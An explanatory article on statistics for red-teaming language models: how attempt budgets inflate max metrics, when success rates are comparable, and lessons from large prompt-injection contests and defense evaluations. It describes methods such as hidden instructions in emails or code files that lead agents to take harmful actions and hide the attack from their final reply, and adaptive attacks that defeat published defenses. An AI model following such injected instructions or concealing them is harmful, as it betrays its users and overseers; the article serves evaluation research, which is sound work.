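# Max and mean metrics for comparing red teams of unequal size

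## Why a larger red team finds a better best exploit

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it to find out how it fails. The name comes from military exercises in which one group played the enemy, and computer security adopted it before AI did. The target is usually a language model or a product built on one, and the failure is something its developer meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon or leaking private data. Developers use the results to repair the system, and sometimes to decide whether to release it.

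*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 published examples. People carried out the attacks in 38 of them and software in the other 190. The people ranged from crowdworkers with no special training to licensed professionals and security practitioners, so red teams can be divided into three kinds. An expert team is small and skilled. A crowd is many people attacking the same targets, usually with very uneven skill and effort. An automated attacker is a program, often itself a language model, that writes attacks and revises them based on the target's replies.

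Red teams work at very different scales. In one simulation, Feffer and colleagues had a single attacking model launch 22,500 attacks on five target models, far more than a panel of specialists could type. This difference makes it hard to tell whether automated or human teams are better, because the main result of a red-teaming exercise is often the worst failure the team found, or whether it found one at all, and both depend heavily on how many times the team tried.

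### Attempts, scenarios and judges

An attempt is one try at making the target fail. The rule for counting attempts is stated in advance, because a conversation with twenty messages could count as one attempt or as twenty. A scenario is one target system paired with one forbidden outcome, such as a particular chatbot and a particular kind of leak. The judge is the person, program or other model that decides whether an attempt has succeeded. An exploit is a successful attempt or the method behind it.

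There are two basic ways to score a set of judged attempts. The first is the per-attempt success rate, or mean metric, which is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) uses this definition for "attack success rate" (ASR), the proportion of all inputs that produce a jailbroken response, meaning one that breaks the target's rules. Other researchers use ASR for the share of scenarios that a team breaks at least once, so the abbreviation is ambiguous on its own.

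The other score is the best result, or max metric. If the judge grades severity, the max is the most severe outcome among all the attempts. If the judge only answers yes or no, the max is whether any attempt succeeded. A team with five successes in 500 attempts has a mean of 1% and a max of "yes". If it makes 500 more attempts with the same skill, the mean should stay near 1%, while the max can only stay the same or go up.

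### One success is enough

Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose for now that the attempts are independent and that all have the same p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

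Suppose each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success. A specialist who makes ten attempts has a 9.6% chance of breaking the scenario. If fifty people of the same skill make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one of their 500 attempts succeeds is 99.3%. Each of them is no more likely to succeed than the specialist, and on average about 45 of the fifty will fail on all ten attempts. But a comparison that records only whether each side broke the system will almost certainly show a success for the crowd and probably a failure for the specialist.

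To match the crowd's 99.3% chance of breaking the scenario, the specialist, with ten attempts, would need a success rate per attempt (p) of 39.5%, roughly forty times the crowd's. A specialist with p = 5%, five times the crowd's rate, would break the scenario 40% of the time.

While np is well below 1, the formula gives a chance close to np, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance. After that, the chance rises more slowly. At p = 1%, the chance passes 50% at 69 attempts and 95% at 299. Beyond that, a yes-or-no max metric is almost useless for ranking teams on the scenario, because nearly every team that large gets a "yes", even mediocre ones.

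Real attempts rarely meet the two assumptions. Suppose that half the scenarios in a test are impossible to break and that p is 2% in the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, and ten attempts still break about 9% of the scenarios. But 500 attempts break only 50% of the scenarios, while the simple formula gives 99.3%. So the formula can be nearly right for a small team and badly wrong for a large one, even when the average rate is correct. The value of p also depends on more than skill. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model and its method fixed and varied only the written instructions. Instructions with examples were associated with higher success rates, and instructions with explicit definitions of harm were associated with lower ones.

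### Graded severity

The same reasoning applies when a judge gives a severity score instead of a yes or no. If an attempt counts as a success when its severity exceeds a chosen level, the formula above gives the chance that a team's best attempt exceeds that level. For example, if severity is normally distributed and the level is three standard deviations above the mean, a single attempt exceeds it with probability 0.135%. The chance that at least one attempt exceeds it is 1.3% with 10 attempts and 49% with 500.

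Averaging over all possible levels gives the expected maximum, the best score that a team of a given size should find on average. For normal draws it has no simple exact formula, but good approximations exist. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give this one for n draws from a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1):

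expected maximum ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

If the severity of independent attempts follows the same normal distribution for both teams, the expected best result is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for n = 10 attempts and 3.04 for n = 500. The larger team's best result is therefore 1.5 standard deviations higher on average, with no difference in skill. To close that gap by skill alone, the smaller team's average attempt would have to be more severe than 93% of the larger team's attempts.

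The larger team's advantage doesn't depend on severity following a bell curve. If two equally skilled teams make 500 and 10 independent attempts, each of the 510 attempts is equally likely to be the most severe. The larger team therefore has a 500/510, or 98%, chance of having made it.

Returns diminish as a team makes more attempts. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the expected maximum of normal draws at 1.539 standard deviations above the average for ten draws, 2.508 for a hundred and 2.746 for two hundred. Going from ten attempts to a hundred thus adds almost a full standard deviation, while doubling the hundred adds only about a quarter of one. For large n, the expected maximum is roughly the average plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln n) (Hjort, 2026, *Anyone for chess?*). This formula is more useful for seeing how fast the maximum grows than for calculating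 it, since it gives 2.15 for ten draws instead of 1.54. The number of attempts enters the formula only through the square root of a logarithm, while the standard deviation multiplies the whole term, so a wider spread of results can make up for having far fewer attempts. A ten-attempt team with the same average as a 500-attempt team would match its expected best if the smaller team's results varied about twice as widely.

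Similarity between attempts reduces the benefit of size, so a large team whose members all copy the same trick from a forum can expect a best result like that of a much smaller, more varied team. Hjort shows that if every pair of attempts has correlation ρ, the size term shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the expected best of 500 attempts falls from 3.04 to about 2.15.

The shape of the distribution matters more than any of this, especially its upper tail, which describes how quickly extreme results become rare. In a normal distribution, a result more than three standard deviations above the mean is about 17 times rarer than one beyond two, and a result beyond four is about 43 times rarer again, so each further step multiplies the number of attempts needed by a larger factor. In a distribution with a fatter tail, that factor grows more slowly, and the same extra attempts add more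 severity. In an exponential distribution, for example, the factor stays at about 2.7 for each further standard deviation.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, p = 1% | Expected best, normal severity | Expected best, exponential severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.51 | 4.19 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 2.75 | 4.88 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 3.04 | 5.79 |

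The last two columns are in standard deviations above the average attempt. Going from ten attempts to 500 raises the expected best result by 1.5 standard deviations under the normal curve and almost 3.9 under the exponential. Failures of AI systems could plausibly have a fat tail, with most attempts finding nothing and a very rare one finding something dreadful. If so, the normal figures understate the advantage of a larger team.

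### The same problem in chess

Psychologists have studied this effect in chess, where the best male players have higher ratings than the best female players and far more men than women play. In *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance*, Charness and Gerchak (1996) asked how much of the gap at the top could be explained by the difference in the number of players. They showed that for several common distributions, the expected best performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the group's size, by about 0.7 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. The differences this predicted between men and women, and between countries, were very close to the real ones.

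A single champion is a noisy measure, however. Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues (2009), in *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?*, instead compared the hundred best German men with the hundred best German women. They concluded that the difference in the number of male and female players would alone produce 96% of the observed gap.

The epidemiologist Michael Knapp replied in 2010 that the 96% figure was too high. *Scientific Explanations of the Performance Gender Gap in Chess and Science* (Brancaccio and Gobet, 2023) recounts his objection; Gobet also co-wrote the paper Knapp criticized. The model behind the figure implied that Germany's strongest player should have a rating of 3010, when no player in Germany had one above 2700. The model was therefore wrong about the upper tail of the distribution, which an argument about maxima depends on. Knapp used players' rankings instead of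 their ratings and found that participation explained about 66% of the gap. Blanch later applied the same method to 24 countries and got results ranging from 53% in Russia to 88% in Slovakia.

Knapp's method has critics too. Smerdon points out in *Men, Women and Nigel Short 2* that ranks discard information, because the 70 rating points that then separated the world's first and second players count the same as the single point between the second and third. Hjort finds that among active players rated 2100 or higher in January 2026, the 14,671 men and 753 women had similar average ratings, about 2242 and 2222, but the men's ratings had a standard deviation of 120 points and the women's 98. Hjort does not dispute that participation matters, but argues that this difference in spread matters too.

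The dispute is over how much of the gap comes from the difference in group size, and hardly anyone says none of it does. Anyone comparing red teams should likewise first calculate how large a lead the extra attempts alone would produce, then ask whether skill is needed to explain the rest. The 3010 rating shows how the first step can go wrong. A correction for size is only as accurate as its assumption about the tail of the distribution, where there is the least data.

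### What an average can bury

Per-attempt success rates do not rise just because a team is large, but replacing the max metric with them risks the opposite mistake.

Suppose two teams make 100 attempts each, and a judge scores the severity of each result from 0 to 10. Every attempt by the first team gets a mildly rude reply, which scores 2. The second team fails 99 times and then gets the system to give complete instructions for something lethal, which scores 10. The first team has a higher average severity (2.0 against 0.1) and a higher success rate (100% against 1%), but only the second team found a problem that should delay a release.

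A team's mean can also fall because it keeps looking for new exploits. If a team finds one serious exploit in its first ten attempts, then spends the next 490 searching elsewhere and finds nothing, its success rate falls from 10% to 0.2%. The exploit is as dangerous as before, and the developer has also learned something from the 490 failures. Had the team stopped at ten, or spent the remaining attempts repeating the exploit that worked, its mean would have been much higher and the developer would have learned less.

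## Choosing the quantity that answers the question

A developer deciding whether to release a model and a manager deciding which red team to rehire may need different numbers from the same log of attempts. The max favors large teams and the mean can penalize a team for searching widely, but each is right for some purposes. Other purposes require a cost, a forecast or a count.

| Question | Quantity | What to fix or state |
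|---|---|---|
| Can anyone break this system? | Best result at a stated budget | The budget and the attackers' access |
| Which team is more productive? | Results at equal budgets | Scenarios, judge and budget |
| Which red-teaming service should we buy? | Results per unit of cost | Planned spending, and what counts as a cost |
| Which of several systems is weakest? | Per-attempt success rate, or success within k attempts | Attackers, forbidden outcomes and k |
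| How many incidents should we expect? | Success rate multiplied by exposure | How people really use the system |
| How much of the weakness have we found? | Number of distinct flaws, against an estimated total | The rule for calling two flaws different |

### The case for the max

If a thief steals a file on the 500th attempt, the 499 failures don't matter. Security researchers therefore judge a defense by the strongest attacker it can withstand. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply this standard to language models, arguing that an evaluation should assume an attacker who knows how the defense works, adapts to it, and has a computing budget that is "not artificially restricted". Real attackers choose their own budgets, so when a tester gives up early, the result depends partly on how long the tester was willing to try.

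Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt to help a model ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, which could have led a developer to deploy them, but an automated search that adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time.

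One objection is that an attack may not matter in practice if it needs a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues accept this argument when the attack needs more computation than current technology can provide, as in cryptography, but not when a cluster of GPUs can break the defense in 24 hours.

A single verified exploit shows that a system can fail, however many attempts it took. Failing to find one means much less if the budget is unknown. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, an attack failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, 200 straight failures would still happen about 5% of the time. The result also applied only to that environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, the attack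 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

The max is suited to judging a system, but not to ranking teams that had different budgets. More attempts show more of what a system will do, but a team with a larger budget may have succeeded because of that budget. If a crowd breaks a system in 500 attempts and a specialist fails to break it in ten, the developer should repair the system, but has little reason yet to prefer the crowd.

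Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break, and they warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses. In their human red-teaming contest, for example, participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. Readers cannot tell from those counts which defense is weaker without knowing how many attempts were made against each.

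### Productivity and cost

A comparison of two attackers' productivity should give both the same scenarios and the same budget. *GPT-Red* (2026) compares two kinds of automated attacker this way. One tests an attack, studies the reply and revises the attack. The other spends the same amount of computing on independent tries. For each number of queries to the target, the paper plots the share of scenarios with at least one success. Both attackers improve with more queries.

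Someone hiring a red team might reasonably object to adjusting for team size, because size is part of what a crowd offers. They may be able to hire fifty crowd members but not fifty people like the specialist. This objection changes the question from skill to value for money, so the comparison must then include prices.

Suppose the crowd from the earlier example, with its 1% chance per attempt, costs $20 an attempt, and the specialist, with a 5% chance, costs $100. Assuming independent attempts, the crowd's 500 have a 99.3% chance of breaking the scenario and cost $10,000, while the specialist's ten have a 40% chance and cost $1,000. But for $10,000 the specialist could make 100 attempts, with a 99.4% chance, and for $1,000 the crowd could make 50, with a 39.5% chance. The two are almost equally good value at either budget.

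The same example shows a problem with dividing results by cost. The specialist's chance of success per $1,000 is 40 percentage points at the smaller budget and about 10 at the larger one, even though the specialist's skill and price are the same. Any program looks more efficient if it stops early. A buyer should therefore compare what each service would deliver for the amount they plan to spend.

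Published claims often combine performance and price. Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarizes a December 2025 study that the company, which runs red-teaming competitions, conducted with Stanford. According to the summary, specialized AI agents can outperform most human professionals at breaking into real computer networks "at a fraction of the cost". An agent could find more without being better value, and vice versa, so each half of the claim needs its own evidence.

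### Forecasting incidents

An operator who wants to know how often a system will fail in use needs the failure rate and the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the failure could happen. The expected number of failures is the sum of the failure probabilities over those occasions. If every occasion has the same probability, this is the rate times the exposure.

The rate and the exposure have to describe the same kind of event. Suppose a chatbot has two million conversations a day, of which 200 are attempts to extract forbidden instructions, and 1% of those attempts succeed. The operator should expect two incidents a day. Multiplying the red team's 1% by all two million conversations would give 20,000, because it treats every conversation as an attack.

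*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of attempts against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests. A success rate from a large automated test like this describes only those requests under those attacks. It is easy to mistake for a forecast, which would also require knowing how often real users make similar requests and how hard they try.

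Even when the average is the right quantity, it can be hard to estimate, because a few unusual inputs may cause most of the failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) samples many replies to the same query and measures how often the unwanted behavior appears. Many queries have a small but nonzero probability of producing it, and much of the risk in deployment often comes from the queries with the highest probabilities.

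If 9,999 of 10,000 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure and the remaining one has a 50% chance, the expected number of failures is 0.51, and that one query accounts for 98% of it. A tester who picked 100 of the queries at random would have a 99% chance of missing it. The researchers therefore study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. The 99th percentile roughly indicates the highest failure probability to expect among 100 queries, and the 99.99th percentile does the same for 10,000.

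### Counting distinct flaws

Neither a success rate nor a best result shows how many flaws are left to find. A team with 1,000 successes may have found 1,000 different flaws or used the same one every time.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they catch. *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, a form of software testing that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. If testers have found S(n) distinct species after n samples and estimate the total at Ŝ, they have found an estimated share of S(n)/Ŝ. Ecologists have estimated that Earth has 8.7 million species, of which scientists have discovered 14%. For a red team, each species would be a distinct flaw.

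Sample coverage is the share of individuals, rather than species, that belong to a species already found. Suppose a system has ten flaws (the species), and one causes 91% of successful attacks (the individuals) while the other nine cause 1% each. A team that has found only the common flaw has 91% sample coverage but has found 10% of the flaws. Repairing that flaw might prevent most incidents if attackers kept to their old methods, but a determined attacker could still use the other nine.

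Researchers can also measure how evenly the successes are spread across categories. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports the Gini-Simpson index, the probability that two confirmed vulnerabilities picked at random belong to different categories. For 100 successes, the index is about 0.18 if 90 are in one category and ten in another, and 0.91 if they are spread evenly over ten categories. A low value is a sign that the search concentrated on a few easy flaws.

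Measuring variety instead of reliability can reverse a ranking of attackers. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs in which language models attacked the same deliberately vulnerable system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, but GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs. The paper recommends Gemini for confirming a vulnerability consistently and GPT-4o-mini for finding as many attack paths as possible.

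That recommendation slightly favors GPT-4o-mini. Only 56 of its runs fully succeeded, so at least 42 of its 98 paths must have stopped short of full exploitation, and different paths can lead to the same flaw. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter measure, the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time. It separately reports how many threat categories the attacks covered and how often a vulnerability could be reproduced.

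### When two success rates are comparable

Researchers use "attack success rate" for different quantities, so two teams' rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this as a problem of statistical inference. Suppose one attack method succeeds 65% of the time in a test and another 40%. The claim that the first method is better also covers attacks and targets outside the test. Each observed rate is only an estimate of a quantity in a wider population, and the comparison is between those two population quantities.

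They give the example of a medical trial that compares the three-year survival rate of patients on standard care with the two-year survival rate of patients on a new treatment. A higher survival rate on the new treatment would not be evidence that it works. If 20% of the surviving patients in each group die each year, 64% are alive after two years and 51% after three, so a useless treatment appears to raise survival by 13 percentage points. Enrolling more patients would only make this false difference look more certain.

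The number of attempts works like the length of the trial. Success within 500 attempts and success within 10 are different population quantities, even if both teams call them ASR. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty in each estimate but doesn't make the two quantities the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make two ASRs comparable:

- **Conceptual coherence:** comparing the underlying population quantities has to make sense for the claim in question.
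- **Measurement validity:** each ASR has to be a valid measurement of its population quantity.

To check the first condition, a reader needs to know what counts as success, which harmful goals the test represents, what resources and information the attackers have, and how the researchers combine individual attempts into one figure. The last item causes a lot of confusion. Suppose there are ten attack templates and ten forbidden outcomes, and each template achieves a different outcome. An attacker who tries every template achieves all ten outcomes, a rate of 100%. The best single template achieves one, a rate of 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found researchers using the same label, "Top-1", for both calculations. They also found published comparisons that fail the condition, including one that compared the best of 392 responses with a single response.

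The choice of goals also affects the comparison. If a model yields to 60% of requests about adult content and 20% of requests about hate speech, the adult-content requests may have been easier. The comparison becomes meaningful if both sets represent what real users ask, though it then describes typical use rather than absolute weakness. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) is unusually explicit about its population. It uses an online game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password, and treats each player's session on a level as a random draw from a population of attackers. Readers can then consider whether people who enjoy such games resemble the attackers a bank should worry about.

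Measurement can fail even when the definitions match. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another study had used to test for prohibited political activity. They judged that complying would clearly violate the relevant OpenAI policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven and would clearly be allowed for two. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety. A judge that makes more mistakes on one side's results can also create a false difference, and so can the equipment. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, the software did not retry when Anthropic's servers were overloaded, so Claude's completion rate partly reflected server capacity over 60 hours in March 2026.

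Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", where the aim is to find examples of bad behavior rather than measure how common it is. This fits the argument for the max, which needs only one real exploit.

### When every system fails

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest public red-teaming contest of its time, which shows what happens to the max with enough attempts. Gray Swan held the contest in March and April 2025 with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 language models acting as agents that could use tools such as a simulated shop or a database of medical records. The organizers set 44 forbidden behaviors, such as revealing another patient's records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

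Every model exhibited every forbidden behavior, so the max was "yes" for all 968 combinations of model and behavior and could not show whether any model was safer than another. This is unsurprising, because the contest's 1.8 million attempts average about 1,860 per combination. Even if each attempt independently had only a 1 in 500 chance of success, that many attempts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one success.

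The success rates did distinguish the models, ranging from 1.5% to 6.7%, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant. The article's chart caption mislabels these rates as how often a model "fails at least once", which is the max rather than the mean and would be 100% for every model.

The rates also have problems. The organizers added OpenAI's o3 late in the contest and note that this may have inflated its rate, presumably because participants had already learned which attacks worked. The average also depends on how it is calculated. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%, but the paper also reports an average of 12.7% in a table that separates types of attack and violation. The two figures must weight the attempts differently, so they should not be used interchangeably.

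A later contest had a similar outcome. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants against 13 models. Participants found at least one successful attack on every model, but the number of successes "differed sharply" between models.

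Another way to separate the models is to lower the budget. The organizers of the 2025 challenge selected 4,700 strong attacks and tested them on 19 models. With one query per behavior, the models violated their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviors. With ten, most were close to 100%. A one-query test could therefore distinguish models that a ten-query test could not. How far the budget has to fall depends on the models and attacks. In a later Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers broke through Opus 4.5's defenses 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Some rivals' rates reached 92%, so success within 100 attempts still separated the models.

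### When a low success rate misleads

Switching to the mean can hide a weakness that matters when attackers can retry. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) tested two defenses on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. One, SAGE, instructs the model to assess whether a request is harmful before answering it. The other is a separate classifier that blocks requests it classifies as harmful. The researchers disguised 100 harmful requests and submitted each one 100 times, making 10,000 attempts against each defense.

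SAGE stopped 99.8% of the attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%. Attackers succeeded 23 times against SAGE and 444 times against the classifier, so SAGE looks about 19 times safer by number of successes. But an attacker with 100 tries at each request would have succeeded at least once on 12 of the requests under SAGE and 10 under the classifier. Zhang and colleagues note that the sample is too small to establish which of the two results is worse.

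The 444 successes against the classifier came from ten requests, an average of 44 in 100 tries for each. The 23 against SAGE came from 12 requests, about two each. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which assumes that every request is equally easy to break, predicts about 21 broken requests for SAGE and 99 for the classifier. It overestimates both, but the error is much larger for the classifier because the successes against it were concentrated in a few requests.

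The designs of the two defenses may explain this. The classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, so a request that gets past it once gets past it every time. Under SAGE, the model produces its safety verdict and its answer in one reply, with some randomness, so each retry gives the attacker another chance at a favorable verdict. On two other models of similar size, the attacker broke 59 and 17 requests under SAGE but only 9 on each under the classifier.

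Zhang and colleagues also found a case in which two attacks had similar max scores but very different means. With no defense in place, they compared the disguised requests with an attack that randomly scrambles a request's spelling and capitalization. On two models, the disguise succeeded at least once in 100 tries on 95 and 96 of 100 requests, and scrambling did so on 89 and 92. But about half of all attempts with the disguise succeeded, compared with 11% and 17% with scrambling. The disguise typically needed fewer than two tries to succeed, while scrambling needed more than ten. A service that suspended accounts after five refused requests would probably stop most of the scrambling attacks and few of the disguised ones.

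## Counting attempts, hours and money

A service that suspends accounts after a few refusals limits how many messages attackers can send. A company that hires specialists limits the money spent on them, and a developer with a release date limits the days available for testing. Two teams that make the same number of attempts may spend very different amounts of time and money, so anyone comparing teams on equal budgets has to state whether attempts, time or money is held equal.

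### Choosing a unit in advance

Researchers count effort in several units, from a single message to a complete run of an automated attacker. For example, data from Crucible, a platform for AI security challenges, are grouped into sessions.

| Unit | What counts as one | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Message | One input to the target | Preparation |
| Conversation | One fresh start with the target | The number of messages |
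| Judged submission | One result that the attacker sends to the judge | Tries that the attacker discarded |
| Session | One person's sitting on one scenario | The number of tries in the sitting |
| Person | One participant | How long the participant worked |
| Automated run | One launch of the attacking program | Every query inside the run |

Counting attempts in larger units can make a persistent attacker look efficient. If a program sends 1,000 queries and only the last one succeeds, its success rate is 100% per run and 0.1% per query.

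A workable rule is to count as an attempt every new conversation in which the target could have produced a success, whether or not anyone submitted it to the judge. People and programs both have to query the target, so the count means the same thing for both. The rule needs a cap on conversation length. If an attacker can rewind a conversation and try a different continuation, each continuation should count as another attempt.

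Some questions need a different unit, such as messages if the defense reacts to each message, or dollars if a buyer is choosing between services. Before collecting any data, the organizers should write down the unit and how they will treat duplicates, server errors and abandoned conversations. Otherwise, they can see the results and then pick the unit that favors one side. They should also log each message with its time and cost, because messages can be grouped into conversations later but can't be recovered from a total number of conversations.

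### One contest, three success rates

The prompt injection contest that CAISI described shows how much the unit matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full counts. Participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a code file. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep its final reply from revealing the attack.

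The 464 participants held 271,588 chats, made 67,634 submissions and achieved 8,648 successes. The same successes amount to 3.2% of chats, 12.8% of submissions, or an average of 18.6 per participant.

A chat was a single try at one model and scenario. The participant saw the agent's response but no verdict, then decided whether to submit the attack for judging. Chats averaged four per submission. The 12.8% therefore depends partly on how well participants recognized promising results. Someone who held 100 chats and submitted only the five that had clearly worked would have a success rate of 100% per submission and 5% per chat.

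Dziemian and colleagues divide by the number of chats to calculate attack success rates. This is better for comparing participants with an automated attacker that sends every attempt to a judge. If such an attacker succeeded on 5% of its attempts, its success rate would be much lower than the participants' rate per submission but higher than their rate per chat. The rate per chat may slightly understate the participants' success, since a successful chat that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

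The organizers also removed repeated attacks against the same model and scenario. They identified repeats by MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes if any character does, so a copy with one extra space still counted as a new attempt.

This rule also discards repeats that other researchers deliberately count, such as the 100 copies of each disguised request that Zhang and colleagues sent in *Depth, Not Breadth*. Removing duplicates would reduce their 10,000 attempts against each defense to 100. If a successful copy were kept whenever there was one, the mean would become the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, and SAGE would no longer look safer than the classifier.

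### Fifty people did most of the work

Few participants were near the average of 18.6 successes. The top 50 accounted for about 88% of the chats, submissions and successes. The 50 most active people averaged roughly 4,800 chats, compared with 79 for the other 414. The 50 most successful people averaged about 150 successes, compared with 2.5 for everyone else.

Dziemian and colleagues say this pattern suggests that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Their figures are at least as much evidence of persistence. The 50 most active participants held about 88% of the chats, and no group of 50 had more than about 88% of the successes, so the most active participants' success rate per chat was about average at best. This doesn't show that they lacked skill, because they may have chosen harder targets.

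For the same reason, the number of people is a poor measure of a crowd's size. Another 414 casual participants like those in this contest would have added only 12% more chats. One person's attempts also tend to resemble each other, which affects how far we can generalize from them.

Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as they would at a constant success rate. A contest with twice as many attempts would probably have reported about twice as many successes, even if its participants were no better.

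The lines were not perfectly straight. Successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and Meta's SecAlign rose faster for a while between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them. SecAlign's line also had a flat stretch because its server was temporarily unavailable.

The unequal effort does not explain the main differences between models. Participants made about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 against Claude Opus 4.5. They broke Gemini on all 37 scenarios in the two main rounds and Opus on 13. Gemini faced 1.6 times as many attempts, but the attackers' success rate per attempt was 17 times as high against Gemini (8.5%) as against Opus (0.5%).

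### Effort that the count leaves out

If the contest's organizers had logged only submissions, they would have missed about 204,000 chats, three-quarters of the total. Even more work can go uncounted with automated attackers, because their programs try and discard attacks before producing the ones that researchers evaluate.

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from *Depth, Not Breadth*, gives enough detail to see this. Its defense turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, because models are less likely to obey instructions in an image. One of the paper's automated attackers uses an AI agent to write, test and revise attack templates. It produced 225 templates for each target model and each form of input, text or image.

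The search tested 225 templates on a set of 25 tasks. If every template ran once on every task, the search made 5,625 attempts per model and form of input. The researchers then used the best five templates in the final evaluation, so a reader could reasonably count the attempts as five, 225 or 5,625.

An attack that looks fixed can still have taken hidden effort to develop. The same paper tests seven "static" templates, which stay the same throughout the evaluation. A coding agent had first tried more than 30 candidates, using examples of successes and failures, and the researchers kept the seven that worked most consistently. They say that "static" describes the evaluation and does not mean that no search took place.

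Attackers also build on other people's work. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with four attacks devised by humans and reads research papers to find more. It used 82 model calls to add new attacks to its library, a figure that doesn't include the work behind the original four attacks or the papers. The program reached most of its success rate with the human attacks alone, succeeding on 75% of test prompts against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 82% with the full library.

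Human teams also borrow attacks. After the prompt injection contest, the organizers ran 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 on the other models, where the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Each success against Opus had taken about 200 attempts, a success rate of 0.5%. A team that started with those 44 attacks could break most of the other models within a few tries and appear far more skilled than the people who had found them.

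No count can include everything an attacker has ever learned, so it is reasonable to count all work done for the comparison, including development and tuning, and to give both sides the same public material. Each team should also list any private attacks or tools it brings. If participants can see each other's successes during the test, the crowd's later attempts depend on its earlier ones, so the organizers should record when the sharing began.

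### A hundred copies of one attempt

Some counts are too high because the attempts are not separate. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that each of the n attempts is a new chance to succeed. Zhang and colleagues discovered, while preparing a larger experiment, that a hundred of their attempts were the same attempt repeated.

Their disguise always turned a given request into the same text. They had also fixed the target's random seed and set its temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Repeated attempts at the same request therefore got essentially the same answer, and the only differences came from small numerical variations in how the server processed groups of requests.

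Every reply really came from the model, so reading the replies one at a time would not have revealed the problem. The per-attempt success rate was still valid for a single try, but the rate of success within 100 attempts was not. Suppose that 5% of requests succeed and that each request always gets the same result. An attacker who tries each request 100 times still succeeds on only 5% of them, while the formula predicts 99.4%.

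The researchers checked 95 sets of stored results and found the fault in exactly those where the disguise was fixed. They raised the temperature to 1 and ran the main experiments again. They also did this for the scrambling attack, although its text already varied, because changing the temperature for only one attack would have made the comparison unfair.

They recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of draws (sampled replies), then taking the median over all requests. A request with 98 distinct replies in 100 draws scores 0.98, and one with 100 identical replies scores 0.01. After the repair, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main experiments.

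A low value is a reason to investigate, but it can also occur when the defense is working, as when a filter blocks a hundred different attacks with the same standard refusal. A high value doesn't prove that the attempts were separate chances, because a model can word the same refusal in a hundred ways.

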